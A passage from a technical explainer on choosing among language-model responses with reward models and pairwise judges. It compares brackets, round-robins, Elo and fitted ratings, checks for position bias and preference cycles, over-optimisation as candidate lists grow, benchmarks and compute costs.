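Swiss pairing did no better than a bracket, as expected with three rounds. The gap of 0.33 points is a single problem. The gain from double elimination is also uncertain, because luck in the draw could explain much of it. When Guan and Du drew the single-elimination bracket at random five times, its accuracy ranged from 68.67% to 71.33%. In a second chess task, which asked for the strongest move, double elimination did worse than single elimination with GPT-5.2 and better with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

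The round-robin has a clearer advantage. It got 17 more problems right than the bracket, although it took four times as many comparisons and Guan and Du tried it only on this task. It also beat double elimination, contrary to the single-best model's prediction. The model probably underestimates the round-robin here because many lists contain several correct responses, and these win most of their comparisons against the incorrect ones.

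The *Reward Reasoning Model* paper found a much smaller gain on competition mathematics. It compared a bracket with Elo ratings based on a round-robin. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating R and predicts that player i will beat player j with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400)).

After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the predicted probability of a win, and K sets the step size. E is calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale.

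| Selector, eight responses per problem | 7B judge | 32B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket, one vote per comparison | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Elo, one vote per comparison | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Bracket, eight votes per comparison | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Elo, eight votes per comparison | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Going from seven comparisons to 28 added 0.3 points for both judges, though the larger judge was already close to the oracle. With eight votes per comparison, Elo used 224 calls per problem and scored 0.1 points higher than the bracket, which used 56.

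### Five votes from one judge or from five

Repeated votes can help only if the judge can correct a mistake on another attempt. Guan and Du tested this by replacing their panel with one general judge that only had to say which solution was better. They tried one vote per comparison and then five, and changed nothing else. The table also shows a method in which the panel approves or rejects each response separately and the response with the most approvals wins. GPT-5.2 generated all the responses.

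| Judging method | AIME | Harvard-MIT tournament | Legal chess moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket, one general vote | 66.67% | 27.96% | 59.33% |
| Bracket, five general votes | 69.33% | 31.18% | 61.67% |
| Approval of single responses, five aspects | 78.00% | 36.56% | 62.00% |
| Bracket, five aspects | 82.67% | 39.78% | 70.00% |

On AIME, adding four general votes to each comparison gained four problems out of 150, while using five votes on different aspects gained 24. The general judge seems to have made mostly the same mistakes each time.

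If a judge is right 75% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of five is right 90% of the time. But if the judge is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs and only 30% of the time on the rest, where the wrong response is persuasive, its average accuracy is still 75%, yet a majority of five is right only 78% of the time. Voting makes each verdict more predictable, which on the difficult pairs lowers accuracy from 30% to 16%.

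Judges that check for different things should be less likely to make the same mistake, and accuracy rose as Guan and Du added aspects. But the aspect prompts may also be better instructions. Even with a single vote, asking a judge which solution has fewer calculation errors could be more accurate than asking which is better. Taking five votes from one of the aspect judges would separate the two effects. On both mathematics tests, approving responses one at a time on five aspects also beat five general votes in a bracket, so the instructions mattered more there than whether judging was pointwise or pairwise.

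### Judges that read more than two responses at once

A judge that picks one of g responses in each call eliminates the other g − 1, so it needs about (n − 1) / (g − 1) calls to find a winner among n responses. Toshniwal and colleagues tested four group sizes in GenSelect, with 64 solutions to each mathematics problem.

| Solutions per call | Calls | Rounds | Solutions read in total | Accuracy, one tournament | Accuracy, vote over eight tournaments |
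| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 63 | 6 | 126 | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 21 | 3 | 84 | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 72 | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 68 | 72.1% | 73.4% |

Comparing responses in large groups can find the best one as often as comparing them in pairs, even though picking the best of 16 is harder than picking the better of two. In the single-best model, the best of 64 responses must win six pairwise comparisons, but only two calls with groups of 16. A pairwise judge that is right 90% of the time returns the best response 53% of the time. A judge of larger groups does equally well if it picks the best response in 73% of its calls.

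The context window limits the size of the groups. If the judge needs 16,000 tokens of its 40,960-token window to reason, 16 solutions can have at most 1,560 tokens each. That is enough for the summaries that Toshniwal and colleagues used but not for long reasoning traces or reports. A mistake in a large group can also discard several good responses at once.

Repeating the tournament with the solutions in a new order guards against mistakes that depend on their positions. Toshniwal and colleagues ran 32 shuffled tournaments, comparing solutions in groups of eight, and took a vote among the winning answers. With DeepSeek-R1, this method solved 87.1% of the problems, compared with 84.0% for a plain vote among the 64 solutions.

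*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also repeats shuffled tournaments, but uses them to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward for every report. A report earns a point each time it advances, and its points from all the tournaments determine its reward. A single knockout of eight reports leaves four with no points, but several knockouts with different draws separate the reports better.

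Groups of two are ordinary brackets. Running three brackets took 21 calls per prompt instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs, and training took 67.77 hours instead of 88.59. After the first pass through the training data, the model trained with brackets scored 52.28 on a benchmark of research reports, 6.03 points more than the model trained on all pairs.

This advantage was gone after the second pass, when the model trained with three brackets had fallen to 47.81 and the one trained on all pairs had risen to 50.57. Adding more brackets didn't reliably raise the score. After the first pass, the score was 42.40 with one bracket, 51.01 with two, 52.28 with three, 46.33 with four and 46.98 with eight. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for much of the variation.

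Yang and colleagues also tested groups of four in which two reports advance and the tournament stops when two are left, so each tournament takes three calls. Eight such tournaments, or 24 calls, gave the best score after the second pass (55.09) but the worst of any tournament setting after the first (41.17). Four brackets of pairs, with 28 calls, reached 55.04 after the second pass. Larger groups therefore saved calls without a clear gain in quality.

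### Putting the whole list in order

Sorting responses by fixed scores, whether from a pointwise scorer or from comparisons with one reference, gives a full ranking without further model calls. An error in one score misplaces that response but leaves the others in the right order relative to each other. Other ways of ranking with a pairwise judge differ in how many calls they need and how many responses one mistake can misplace.

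| Method | Comparisons for eight responses | Rounds for eight responses | Comparisons for 64 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated selection by linear search | 28 | 28 | 2,016 |
| Merge sort | at most 17 | at most 11 | at most 321 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 1 | 2,016 |
| Ratings from four opponents each | 16 | 1 | 128 |

Repeated selection finds the best response, removes it from the list and searches the rest for the next best. Wang and colleagues use this method to rank responses with GRAM-R². For eight responses, it takes 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 comparisons if the system doesn't reuse earlier results. A round-robin takes the same number but needs only one round and never compares a pair twice, so it is better for a full ranking. Repeated selection is more useful if the user wants only the top few responses, since finding the top three takes 18 comparisons.

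Repeated search usually makes only small ranking errors. If the best response wrongly loses a comparison, it stays on the list and can still place second by winning the next search. It falls further only if the judge wrongly rejects it again.

Merge sort divides the list into halves, sorts each half in the same way and merges them. To merge two sorted lists, the system repeatedly compares the first response in each and moves the better one to the merged list. Eight responses need four comparisons to form sorted pairs, up to six to merge the pairs into two lists of four, and up to seven for the last merge. The method saves comparisons by assuming that if B beats A and A beats D, then B would also beat D.

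Because of this assumption, one mistake can move a response up several places. Number the responses from 1 (the best) to 8, and suppose the last merge combines the lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8. It starts by comparing response 1 with response 5. If the judge wrongly prefers response 5, the final order is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8. The system never compares response 5 with responses 2, 3 and 4, so response 5 comes first although it would have lost to all three.

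In a round-robin, the same mistake has much less effect. Responses 1 and 2 tie with six wins each, and responses 4 and 5 tie with four each. If ties are broken by the direct comparison between the two responses, 1 ranks ahead of 2 and 4 ahead of 5, which restores the correct order.

A knockout bracket also produces a rough ranking, since better responses tend to survive longer. *An Analysis of Tournament Structure* (2016) compared tournament formats for eight players of different strengths, assuming the stronger player always wins. A bracket reliably identified only the winner, double elimination with a seeded draw identified the top four in order, and a round-robin ranked all eight correctly. When eight players are drawn at random, the two best are in the same half of the bracket 43% of the time, so the second-best can't reach the final.

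Seeding keeps strong responses apart until the late rounds. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) seed eight responses by comparing seven of them with the eighth, a reference that the language model wrote with its randomness turned off. They then run a bracket in which the top seed meets the bottom one, and rank responses eliminated in the same round by their average scores. The two stages take 14 comparisons, and they report that the resulting rewards are nearly as accurate as those from comparing all 28 pairs. They also found that drawing the bracket at random made the ranking worse. Guan and Du saw little effect from the draw, but they measured only the winner's quality.

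Repeating a knockout tournament with random draws is a poor way to rank a whole list. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulated listening tests with 8, 16 or 32 audio recordings and judges who made random mistakes. Repeated knockouts ranked the recordings no better than comparing random pairs did, and sometimes worse. Each knockout compares half the recordings only once and provides information mostly about those near the top.

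The most accurate rankings in these simulations came from keeping Elo ratings and comparing recordings with similar ratings. Swiss pairing, which works on the same principle, also did well with 16 or more recordings. Comparing two responses of similar quality adds more information than comparing the best with the worst, because the outcome is harder to predict.

### Fitting ratings to a sample of pairs

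A system can also compare only some of the pairs and find the scores that best explain the results. It gives each response i a score s_i and chooses the scores that minimise

−Σ log σ(s_winner − s_loser) + (λ/2) Σ s_i².

The first sum runs over the comparisons and is the loss that developers use to train a discriminative reward model, but here the system fits one score per response instead of a whole model. The second sum is a small penalty that keeps scores finite, because a response that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score.

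If every pair meets once, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their number of wins. The scores become useful when responses have faced different opponents. Suppose response B won two of its four comparisons against opponents with a score of 2, while D won three of four against opponents with a score of −1. The fit ranks B well ahead of D, even though D won more often. Winning half the comparisons against opponents with a score of 2 implies a score of 2, while winning three-quarters against opponents with a score of −1 implies −1 + ln 3, or about 0.1.

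*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to choose among computer programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 programs for a problem and compares each with four others picked at random, which takes 40 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. Across 192 competition problems, a random program was correct 61% of the time, the one with the highest fitted score 72%, and the oracle's choice 83%. Comparing about a fifth of the pairs therefore gave half the possible gain over a random choice.

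The system then has the language model improve the better programs over three cycles, and compares each of the final programs with ten others. On the 64 hardest problems, the chosen program was correct 42% of the time after two cycles and 50% at the end. Zhou and colleagues credit the rise to the extra comparisons, but the programs had also been through another improvement cycle, so the figures don't show how much the comparisons contributed.

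Opponents can be chosen by their current rank instead of at random. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each new response with the current best, median and worst, starting as soon as the first responses arrive. Eight responses take at most 18 comparisons, because the second response has only one possible opponent and the third has two. Raw win rates would be misleading here, since the current best is compared with every new response while others may never be compared again.

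This scheme supplied rewards for reinforcement learning on prompts where all eight answers were correct or all were wrong. The trained model averaged 53.9 on six reasoning and coding benchmarks, compared with 53.5 when the rewards came from all 28 pairs. This small difference suggests that using ten fewer comparisons did no harm.

Sampling opponents saves little on short lists. For its own reinforcement learning, the *Reward Reasoning Model* paper samples four random opponents for each of eight responses and computes Elo ratings from the results. This takes 32 comparisons, four more than comparing every pair once.

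A mistaken verdict changes the fitted scores of the two responses compared and, to a lesser extent, those of their other opponents. A mistake matters more when each response has few comparisons. With four opponents, it changes a quarter of a response's results, while in a round-robin of eight it changes a seventh. The sampled comparisons must also connect all the responses. If A to D meet only each other, and so do E to H, the results can't show which group is better.

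### When only the top few places matter

A system that keeps the best three of eight responses as training data doesn't need to know the order of the other five. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2020) gives the example of a video site that shows 30 of its hundreds of candidates. The site can first find the best 30 and then rank only those.

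Their method adapts quickselect, a standard algorithm for finding the largest few items in a list. To find the best three of eight responses, the system picks one at random and compares the other seven with it. What happens next depends on how many beat it:

- If exactly three do, they are the top three and the search is over.
- If two do, they and the chosen response are the top three.
- If more than three do, the system repeats the procedure among those winners.
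- If fewer than two do, it keeps them and the chosen response, and fills the remaining places from the others in the same way.

The first step is the same as scoring against a reference response, and all its comparisons fit in one round. Here, though, a badly chosen reference adds only another round, because the system then picks a new reference from the responses that are still undecided.

For a judge that makes mistakes, Ren and colleagues repeat each comparison until the result is clear or the two items appear about equally good. Suppose the aim is to find k items, each of which would beat any item left out with probability at least ½ − ε, and to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method needs

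O((n / ε²) log(k/δ))

comparisons on average, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number of places, k, appears only inside the logarithm. Finding the top ten therefore costs only moderately more than finding the winner. For δ = 0.05, the logarithm rises from 3.0 to 5.3. As with KNOCKOUT, the proof requires consistent preferences and independent errors.

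Once a bracket has found the best response, finding the second-best takes few extra comparisons. If the judge makes no mistakes, the second-best response can have lost only to the best one. In a bracket of eight, the winner has beaten three opponents, so two more comparisons among those three find the second-best. The total is nine comparisons, compared with 13 for two separate searches.

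## Finding out why the wrong response was chosen

A system can return a wrong response because the list contained no correct one, because the judge preferred the wrong one, or because the search dropped the correct one before comparing the two. Extra comparisons fix only some of these failures, so a developer should find the cause before adding more. Developers need test prompts with known answers to check the list and the effect of its length, but not to check presentation order, cycles or the draw.

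### Did the list contain a correct response?

The first check takes no model calls. The developer marks every response against the answer key, then separates prompts with no correct response from those where the system had a correct response but chose a wrong one. Guan and Du did this for their tournament with 16 responses per problem.

| Problems | Language model | Tournament correct | No correct response on the list | Correct response passed over | Success when a correct response was available |
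| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 13.3% | 1.3% | 98% |
| Harvard-MIT | GPT-5.2 | 41.9% | 57.0% | 1.1% | 97% |
| Harvard-MIT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1% | 34.4% | 6.5% | 90% |
| Legal chess moves | GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 19.0% | 8.7% | 89% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.0% | 34.3% | 13.7% | 79% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% | 55% |

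With GPT-5.2 on the Harvard-MIT problems, a perfect judge would add only 1.1 points. Any larger improvement has to come from better responses, which requires a longer list, a different prompt or a stronger language model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a perfect judge would add about 13 points with either language model, so the selection is also worth improving.

Generating more responses doesn't always help. If the language model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, another 16 responses will include a correct one 56% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, they will include one only 15% of the time.

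When the system rejects a correct response, the quickest next step is to compare that response directly with the one it chose instead, several times in each order.

- If the correct response wins consistently, the judge can tell the two apart, and the search lost the correct response to something else. Cycles and the draw are the likely causes.
- If the verdict changes with the order or between calls, the judge is close to guessing on this pair.
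- If the wrong response wins every time, the judge is at fault, and more votes will only confirm its mistake.

Apart from ties, a pointwise scorer with stored scores can fail only in the third way. Guan and Du reviewed their selection failures and found two recurring causes: a narrow majority of the judges voted for the wrong solution, or a correct solution faced another strong one early and was eliminated.

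### Does the verdict depend on the order?

The swap test runs each pair in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. Guan and Du report a related figure, the share of calls in which the judge preferred the response shown first. A share of 0.5 means no overall bias. The reported shares ranged from 0.32 (GPT-5.2's solutions to AIME problems) to 0.68 (Qwen3 8B's solutions to Harvard-MIT problems).

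GPT-5-mini was the judge in both cases. On the Harvard-MIT problems alone, it chose the first response 35% of the time when comparing GPT-5.2's solutions and 68% of the time when comparing Qwen3 8B's. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the responses as well as the judge, and a correction measured on one language model's responses could worsen the bias on another's. Some judges are more consistent, such as GPT-4o, which favoured the earlier response in every form of judgment tested in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025).

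The first-position rate also gives a minimum for the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped. A pair with a consistent verdict contributes one win for each position, so only inconsistent pairs can move the rate away from 0.5. If the rate is f, at least |2f − 1| of the pairs are inconsistent. Rates of 0.32 and 0.68 both imply at least 36%. This assumes that the rate leaves out calls where the judge had no preference, as a neutral value of 0.5 suggests.

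The system also needs a rule for pairs with inconsistent verdicts, and the best rule depends on the search:

- **Tie.** Each response gets half a win. This suits a round-robin or fitted ratings, but a bracket needs a winner.
- **Random choice.** This works in a bracket, but the same bracket may return a different response on the next run.
- **Keep the current best.** This suits linear search, where it protects a good current best from lucky challengers.
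- **Average the probabilities.** This rule, which Wang and colleagues use in GRAM, takes account of how strong each preference was but requires access to the probabilities.

None of these rules can recover information that the judge doesn't have. If the judge gives inconsistent verdicts on a third of the pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, and the system settles those at random, its expected accuracy across all such pairs is at most about 83%, even if the judge is right about the rest. A better judge or more specific instructions will then help more than another tournament format.

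### Do the preferences form cycles?

If the correct response lost the tournament but beats the chosen one in a direct comparison, the judge's preferences contain a cycle or some verdicts were due to chance. To test for cycles, the system compares every pair among three responses and checks whether each response beats one of the others.

Guan and Du found that 89 to 98% of triples were free of cycles. This is less impressive than it may seem, because a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would reach 75%. The rate was lowest for GPT-5-mini judging how well solutions handled edge cases, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Flash judging logical soundness.

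These figures describe individual judges, but a vote among five judges decided each match. A vote can produce a cycle even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the responses B, A, E, a second ranks them A, E, B, and a third ranks them E, B, A. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer A to E, and two prefer E to B. The test should therefore use the judges' combined verdicts.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, count lists with at least one cycle rather than triples. From *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, they took prompts with four responses each and had each judge compare all six pairs of responses. Cycles appeared in 5.0% of the lists with GPT-5.2 as the judge and in 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with the 62.5% expected if a coin toss decided each comparison.

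They recommend this rate as a check on a judge's stability that needs no answer key. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge that always preferred the longer response would never produce a cycle. It also depends on how often the judge declares a tie, since a tied pair can't be part of a cycle. Using Qwen3 32B as the judge, Liu and colleagues found cycles in 6.7% of lists with their most accurate prompt, which was right 85.7% of the time. A more cautious prompt produced more ties and cut the rate to 2.3%, but its accuracy was 76.8%.

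Written reasoning can have a similar effect. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that having the judge reason before its verdict made pairwise preferences more accurate but also more cyclic. GPT-4o produced cycles less often than Llama 3.1 8B, so a stronger judge may help. Rewording the prompt is less promising. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 produces many cycles, and that an earlier attempt to reduce them with six prompt templates had limited success.

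A cycle is more worrying when the responses in it differ greatly in quality. If three responses are about equally good, it makes little difference which one wins. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a useful design because it tests some triples of language models with similar win rates and others with large gaps between them.

A cycle among the weaker responses can't change the result either, because every search returns a response that beats all the others, as long as the verdicts don't change between calls. A system can check whether the winner of a bracket of eight is such a response without comparing all 28 pairs. The winner has already beaten three opponents, so only four more comparisons are needed. If it wins all four, any other draw would have produced the same result. If it loses one, the preferences contain a cycle, and a different draw could have eliminated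 it.

When comparisons form a cycle, the system should first repeat them, since a chance error may disappear. If the cycle remains, the system can compare every pair and look for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Liu and colleagues approximate this order by moving any response with no losses to the front and any with no wins to the back. If there are neither, they take the response with the most wins minus losses. They then drop the verdicts that contradict the order.

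They tested the method in reinforcement learning, not in choosing a response for a user. The trained model scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 51.6% when the rewards were plain win rates and 51.0% when the system reversed conflicting verdicts instead of dropping them. Scores varied by about one point between runs, so these gains are only modest evidence for the method. If the top three responses keep beating each other in a cycle, this judge's verdicts don't identify a clear best response, and a judge with different criteria would be more useful than another way of counting the same verdicts.

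### Does the draw change the winner?

Reshuffling the list and running the search again shows how much the result depends on which responses are compared with each other. It is best to reuse stored verdicts for pairs that have already been compared, because new calls to the judge would mix the effect of the pairings with the judge's randomness.

Guan and Du tried five random draws for each problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 50.3% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 53.8% to 58.1% on the Harvard-MIT problems. With GPT-5.2 on AIME, it ranged from 80.7% to 84.0%. They say the draw had little effect because most problems had several correct responses, so if a bad draw eliminated one, others remained in the bracket.

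The draw matters more when only one of eight responses is correct. Suppose the judge always prefers the correct response to six of its rivals but always prefers the seventh rival to it. The correct response then wins the bracket unless it meets that rival. If the rival loses to all the other responses, the two can meet only in the first round, which has a probability of one in seven. If the rival has an even chance against each of the others, the probability that they meet is three in seven. If the rival beats all the others, they always meet and the wrong response wins every draw, so a result that stays the same when the bracket is reshuffled can still be wrong.

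Small changes in accuracy can also matter when two methods are close. With GPT-5.2 on the Harvard-MIT problems, the tournament's accuracy averaged 38.1% over five draws and ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%. Approving single responses also scored 36.6%, so the tournament had no advantage in its worst draw. Overall accuracy can also stay the same when one problem goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, so counting how many prompts get a different answer after reshuffling is more informative. If many do, the system can run several shuffled brackets and take a vote, or compare every pair.

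### Does accuracy fall as the list grows?

Swapping, testing triples and reshuffling can all miss a judge that is consistently wrong. To detect over-optimisation, the developer has to plot the true quality of the chosen response against the number of candidate responses.

Wang and colleagues did this for GRAM with up to 244 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval 2. They scored the chosen responses with two other reward models. The first, the proxy, was trained on the same kind of preference data as the models used to choose the responses. They call the second the oracle, though not in the sense of an ideal selector. It was trained on human-preference data associated with the test prompts, and its scores stood in for true quality.

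They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the chosen responses depart from what the language model would normally write. For the best of k responses,

KL = log k − (k − 1)/k,

where log is the natural logarithm. This gives 0 for one response, 1.2 for eight, 3.0 for 54 and 4.5 for 244. The divergence grows slowly, so a test with eight or 16 responses reveals little about what will happen with 200.

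Beyond a KL divergence of 3, or about 54 responses, the oracle scores of the baseline models' choices fell. GRAM largely avoided this decline. The discriminative models chose responses with high proxy scores but poor oracle scores, which is consistent with their weaker results on unfamiliar pairs. However, the oracle is itself a reward model, so it may share some errors with the models it evaluates.

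Tests with an answer key avoid that problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark that includes 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Many reward models over-optimised on its programming problems, which come from MBPP-Plus. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in the GRAM-R² paper, where the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell sharply on these problems as the number of responses rose, while that of GRAM-R² held up.

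Frick and colleagues report that the same Skywork model preferred the correct program in 52% of pairs. Because this is above 50%, choosing from longer lists should have given slightly better results if the model's errors had been independent. The decline suggests that a few incorrect programs received very high scores and longer lists were more likely to contain one.

A more exact search makes this kind of failure worse. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct, but the judge prefers the wrong one to any of them with probability 0.9. The wrong response now plays the part of the single best response in the earlier calculations:

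| Method | Returns the wrong response | Returns a correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Linear search | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| Bracket, one vote per comparison | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Bracket, three votes per comparison | 91.8% | 8.2% |

Each improvement to the search makes the response the judge rates highest more likely to win. If accuracy falls when the system adds votes or responses, the developer should therefore change the judge or reduce the number of responses. The best number is the one that gives the highest accuracy on test prompts that the developer didn't use to train or tune the judge.

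With a pointwise scorer, one set of scores is enough to plot the whole curve. Sort N responses by score, and let g_j be 1 if the response in place j is correct and 0 otherwise. If the scores have no ties, the expected accuracy with a random selection of K of these responses is

accuracy(K) = Σ g_j · C(N − j, K − 1) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the response in place j is the highest-scoring one selected. If the top response out of 32 is wrong and all the others are correct, accuracy is 1 − K/32. It falls from 97% with one response to 75% with eight and 0% with 32.

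### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

Most tests of reward models report how often the model prefers the better of two responses. This average weights all pairs equally, but selection depends mainly on the pairs that include the best responses. Suppose a reward model orders 27 of the 28 pairs in a list of eight responses correctly but prefers the second-best response to the best. Its accuracy on pairs is 96.4%, yet it never selects the best response. A reward model that always ranks the best response first but orders the other 21 pairs at random would select the best response every time, even though it is right on only 62.5% of pairs on average.

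Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, turns this into a general bound. If an evaluator orders a share A of all pairs correctly within each task, and there are K candidates, the average loss compared with always choosing the best can be as high as

(1 − A) · K(K − 1)/2,

as a fraction of the full quality scale and up to a maximum of 1. With eight candidates, accuracy on pairs guarantees nothing unless it exceeds 96.4%. With 32, it has to exceed 99.8%. These are worst cases, and a typical judge will lose much less.

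Guan and Du's results show how far the two measures can diverge. Their judges preferred the correct solution in 82.9% of mixed pairs from GPT-5.2 on the Harvard-MIT problems and in 83.7% from Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam. But when a list of 16 contained a correct response, the tournament chose one 97% of the time in the first case and 79% in the second. Such a difference can come from the number of correct responses per list or from the tendency to repeat mistakes.

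In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on both pairs and lists. Each list had one winner and at least two losers, and a model passed only if it chose the winner over every loser. Scores were about 17.5 points lower on lists than on pairs. On prompts about harmful behaviour, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B were almost level on pairs, at 76.4% and 75.9%, but scored 51.8% and 60.3% on lists.

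The list scores were generally better than the pair scores at predicting how well discriminative reward models would choose among five new responses. Accuracy on pairs can still be informative. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its pairs brought larger best-of-n gains in programming and mathematics, though it tested this with only one language model.

PPE measures selection more directly. For each list length K from 1 to 32, it calculates how often the reward model's top choice is correct, averaged over random selections of K responses. Frick and colleagues summarise the curve in three numbers:

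- The highest accuracy at any length shows what the reward model can achieve if the developer chooses n well.
- The accuracy at 32 responses shows what remains after any over-optimisation.
- The average squared difference from the best available response shows how often the model passes over a correct one. Because responses count as either 0 or 1, this is simply the selection failure rate, averaged over all list lengths.

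A large gap between the first two numbers is a clear sign of over-optimisation. None of the numbers predicts accuracy on ordinary prompts, because PPE leaves out lists where all the responses are correct or all are wrong, and most lists where fewer than 10% or more than 90% are correct. Leaving these lists out makes the test more sensitive to the reward model and less dependent on the language model.

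PPE has a separate test for judges that compare responses. It uses five pairs from each list, because Frick and colleagues considered 32-way judgments impractical. Accuracy depended on the judging prompt. Claude 3.5 was right on 68% of the pairs with one prompt and 59% with another, and on mathematics the figures were 86% and 63%. The test doesn't measure how such a judge would do in a knockout tournament or a linear search.

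RewardBench 2 tests selection from short lists. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it has 1,865 samples, most with four responses, in six categories that include factuality, mathematics and safety. A random choice among four is right 25% of the time, which leaves more room to distinguish good reward models than the 50% in a test on pairs. But lists of four can't be used to detect over-optimisation that begins at 50 responses.

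A high place on either benchmark doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. RewardBench 2 scores correlate with later performance at 0.87 across 113 reward models, and PPE scores at 0.80 across nine. Viola calculates that a very poor choice is still possible with either correlation. Benchmarks are useful for choosing a few reward models, which the developer can then test on prompts from the intended use, with the same search and number of responses.

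## Choosing a scheme for a given budget

The compute and time needed to choose a response depend mainly on how many tokens the reward model processes and how many calls must run after earlier ones finish. Let P be the length of the prompt in tokens, L the average length of a response in tokens and n the number of responses. A pointwise call processes P + L tokens, a pairwise call processes P + 2L, and comparing a pair in both orders takes 2P + 4L.

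| Scheme | Input tokens | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent scoring | n(P + L) | 1 |
| Comparison with one reference response | 2(n − 1)(P + 2L) | 1 |
| Knockout bracket | 2(n − 1)(P + 2L) | log₂ n, rounded up |
| Linear search | 2(n − 1)(P + 2L) | n − 1 |
| Round-robin | n(n − 1)(P + 2L) | 1 |
| Scoring all, then a bracket of the top k | n(P + L) + 2(k − 1)(P + 2L) | 1 + log₂ k, rounded up |

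These formulas leave out the judge's instructions and its output. If the responses are much longer than the prompt, the judge processes almost four times as much text in a knockout tournament as in independent scoring, because the tournament needs about twice as many calls and each call is about twice as long.

### A worked example with 32 responses

Suppose a language model has written 32 responses of 2,000 tokens each to a 200-token prompt. Each call to the reward model takes five seconds, and every comparison uses both orders. The last column shows the waiting time if only 16 calls can run at once.

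| Scheme | Calls | Input tokens | Time, unlimited calls | Time, 16 calls at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent scoring | 32 | 70,400 | 5 s | 10 s |
| Scoring all, then a bracket of the top eight | 46 | 129,200 | 20 s | 25 s |
| Comparison with one reference response | 62 | 260,400 | 5 s | 20 s |
| Bracket | 62 | 260,400 | 25 s | 30 s |
| Linear search | 62 | 260,400 | 155 s | 155 s |
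| Round-robin | 992 | 4,166,400 | 5 s | 310 s |

The round-robin is as fast as independent scoring only if the system can run all 992 calls at once. With a limit of 16 simultaneous calls, it becomes the slowest scheme, while linear search takes as long as before because it never runs more than two calls at once. Assuming five seconds for every call slightly underestimates the time the comparison schemes take, since the input to a pairwise call is nearly twice as long.

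Written reasoning adds output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens. Suppose each call writes 1,000 tokens and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The bracket then costs 2.5 times as much as independent scoring, instead of 3.7 times, because the cost now depends more on the number of calls than on their length. But each round adds to the wait. If a call with reasoning takes 30 seconds, independent scoring takes half a minute, the bracket two and a half minutes and linear search more than 15 minutes.

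This calculation assumes that pointwise and pairwise calls produce equally long outputs, but the lengths may differ greatly. *Mid-Harness* (2026) compares ways to choose the next action of an agent that works in a computer terminal. With eight possible actions at a time, a pairwise judge that wrote out its reasoning produced about 125,700 tokens per run, compared with 7,000 for a pointwise scorer and 600 for a judge that read all the actions together. The paper also tests pairwise judges that output only "A" or "B", and suggests that choosing actions well may not require written reasoning.

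Caching reduces the cost of reading. Many servers can store their work on the beginning of an input and reuse it when another call begins with the same text. For independent scoring, the calls share only the prompt, so caching lowers the total from 70,400 tokens to 64,200. Pairwise calls can share the prompt and the response shown first. If each response comes first at least once, C pairwise calls need to process only

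P + L(n + C)

tokens. This is 188,200 for the bracket, 28% less than before, and 2,048,200 for the round-robin, about half. The saving depends on the server having processed the shared text before the other calls start, and a provider may still charge a reduced price for cached tokens.

### Does comparing responses beat scoring them?

The extra cost of comparison is worth paying only if it leads to better choices, and the published results disagree on this.

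The strongest result for independent scoring comes from mathematical proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tests a pointwise scorer called ProofGrader on proofs written by the language model o3, 16 for each of 29 competition problems from 2025. Human experts scored all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. ProofGrader, which also uses o3, reads a proof with a reference solution and a marking scheme for the problem, scores the proof five times on the same scale, and takes the median.

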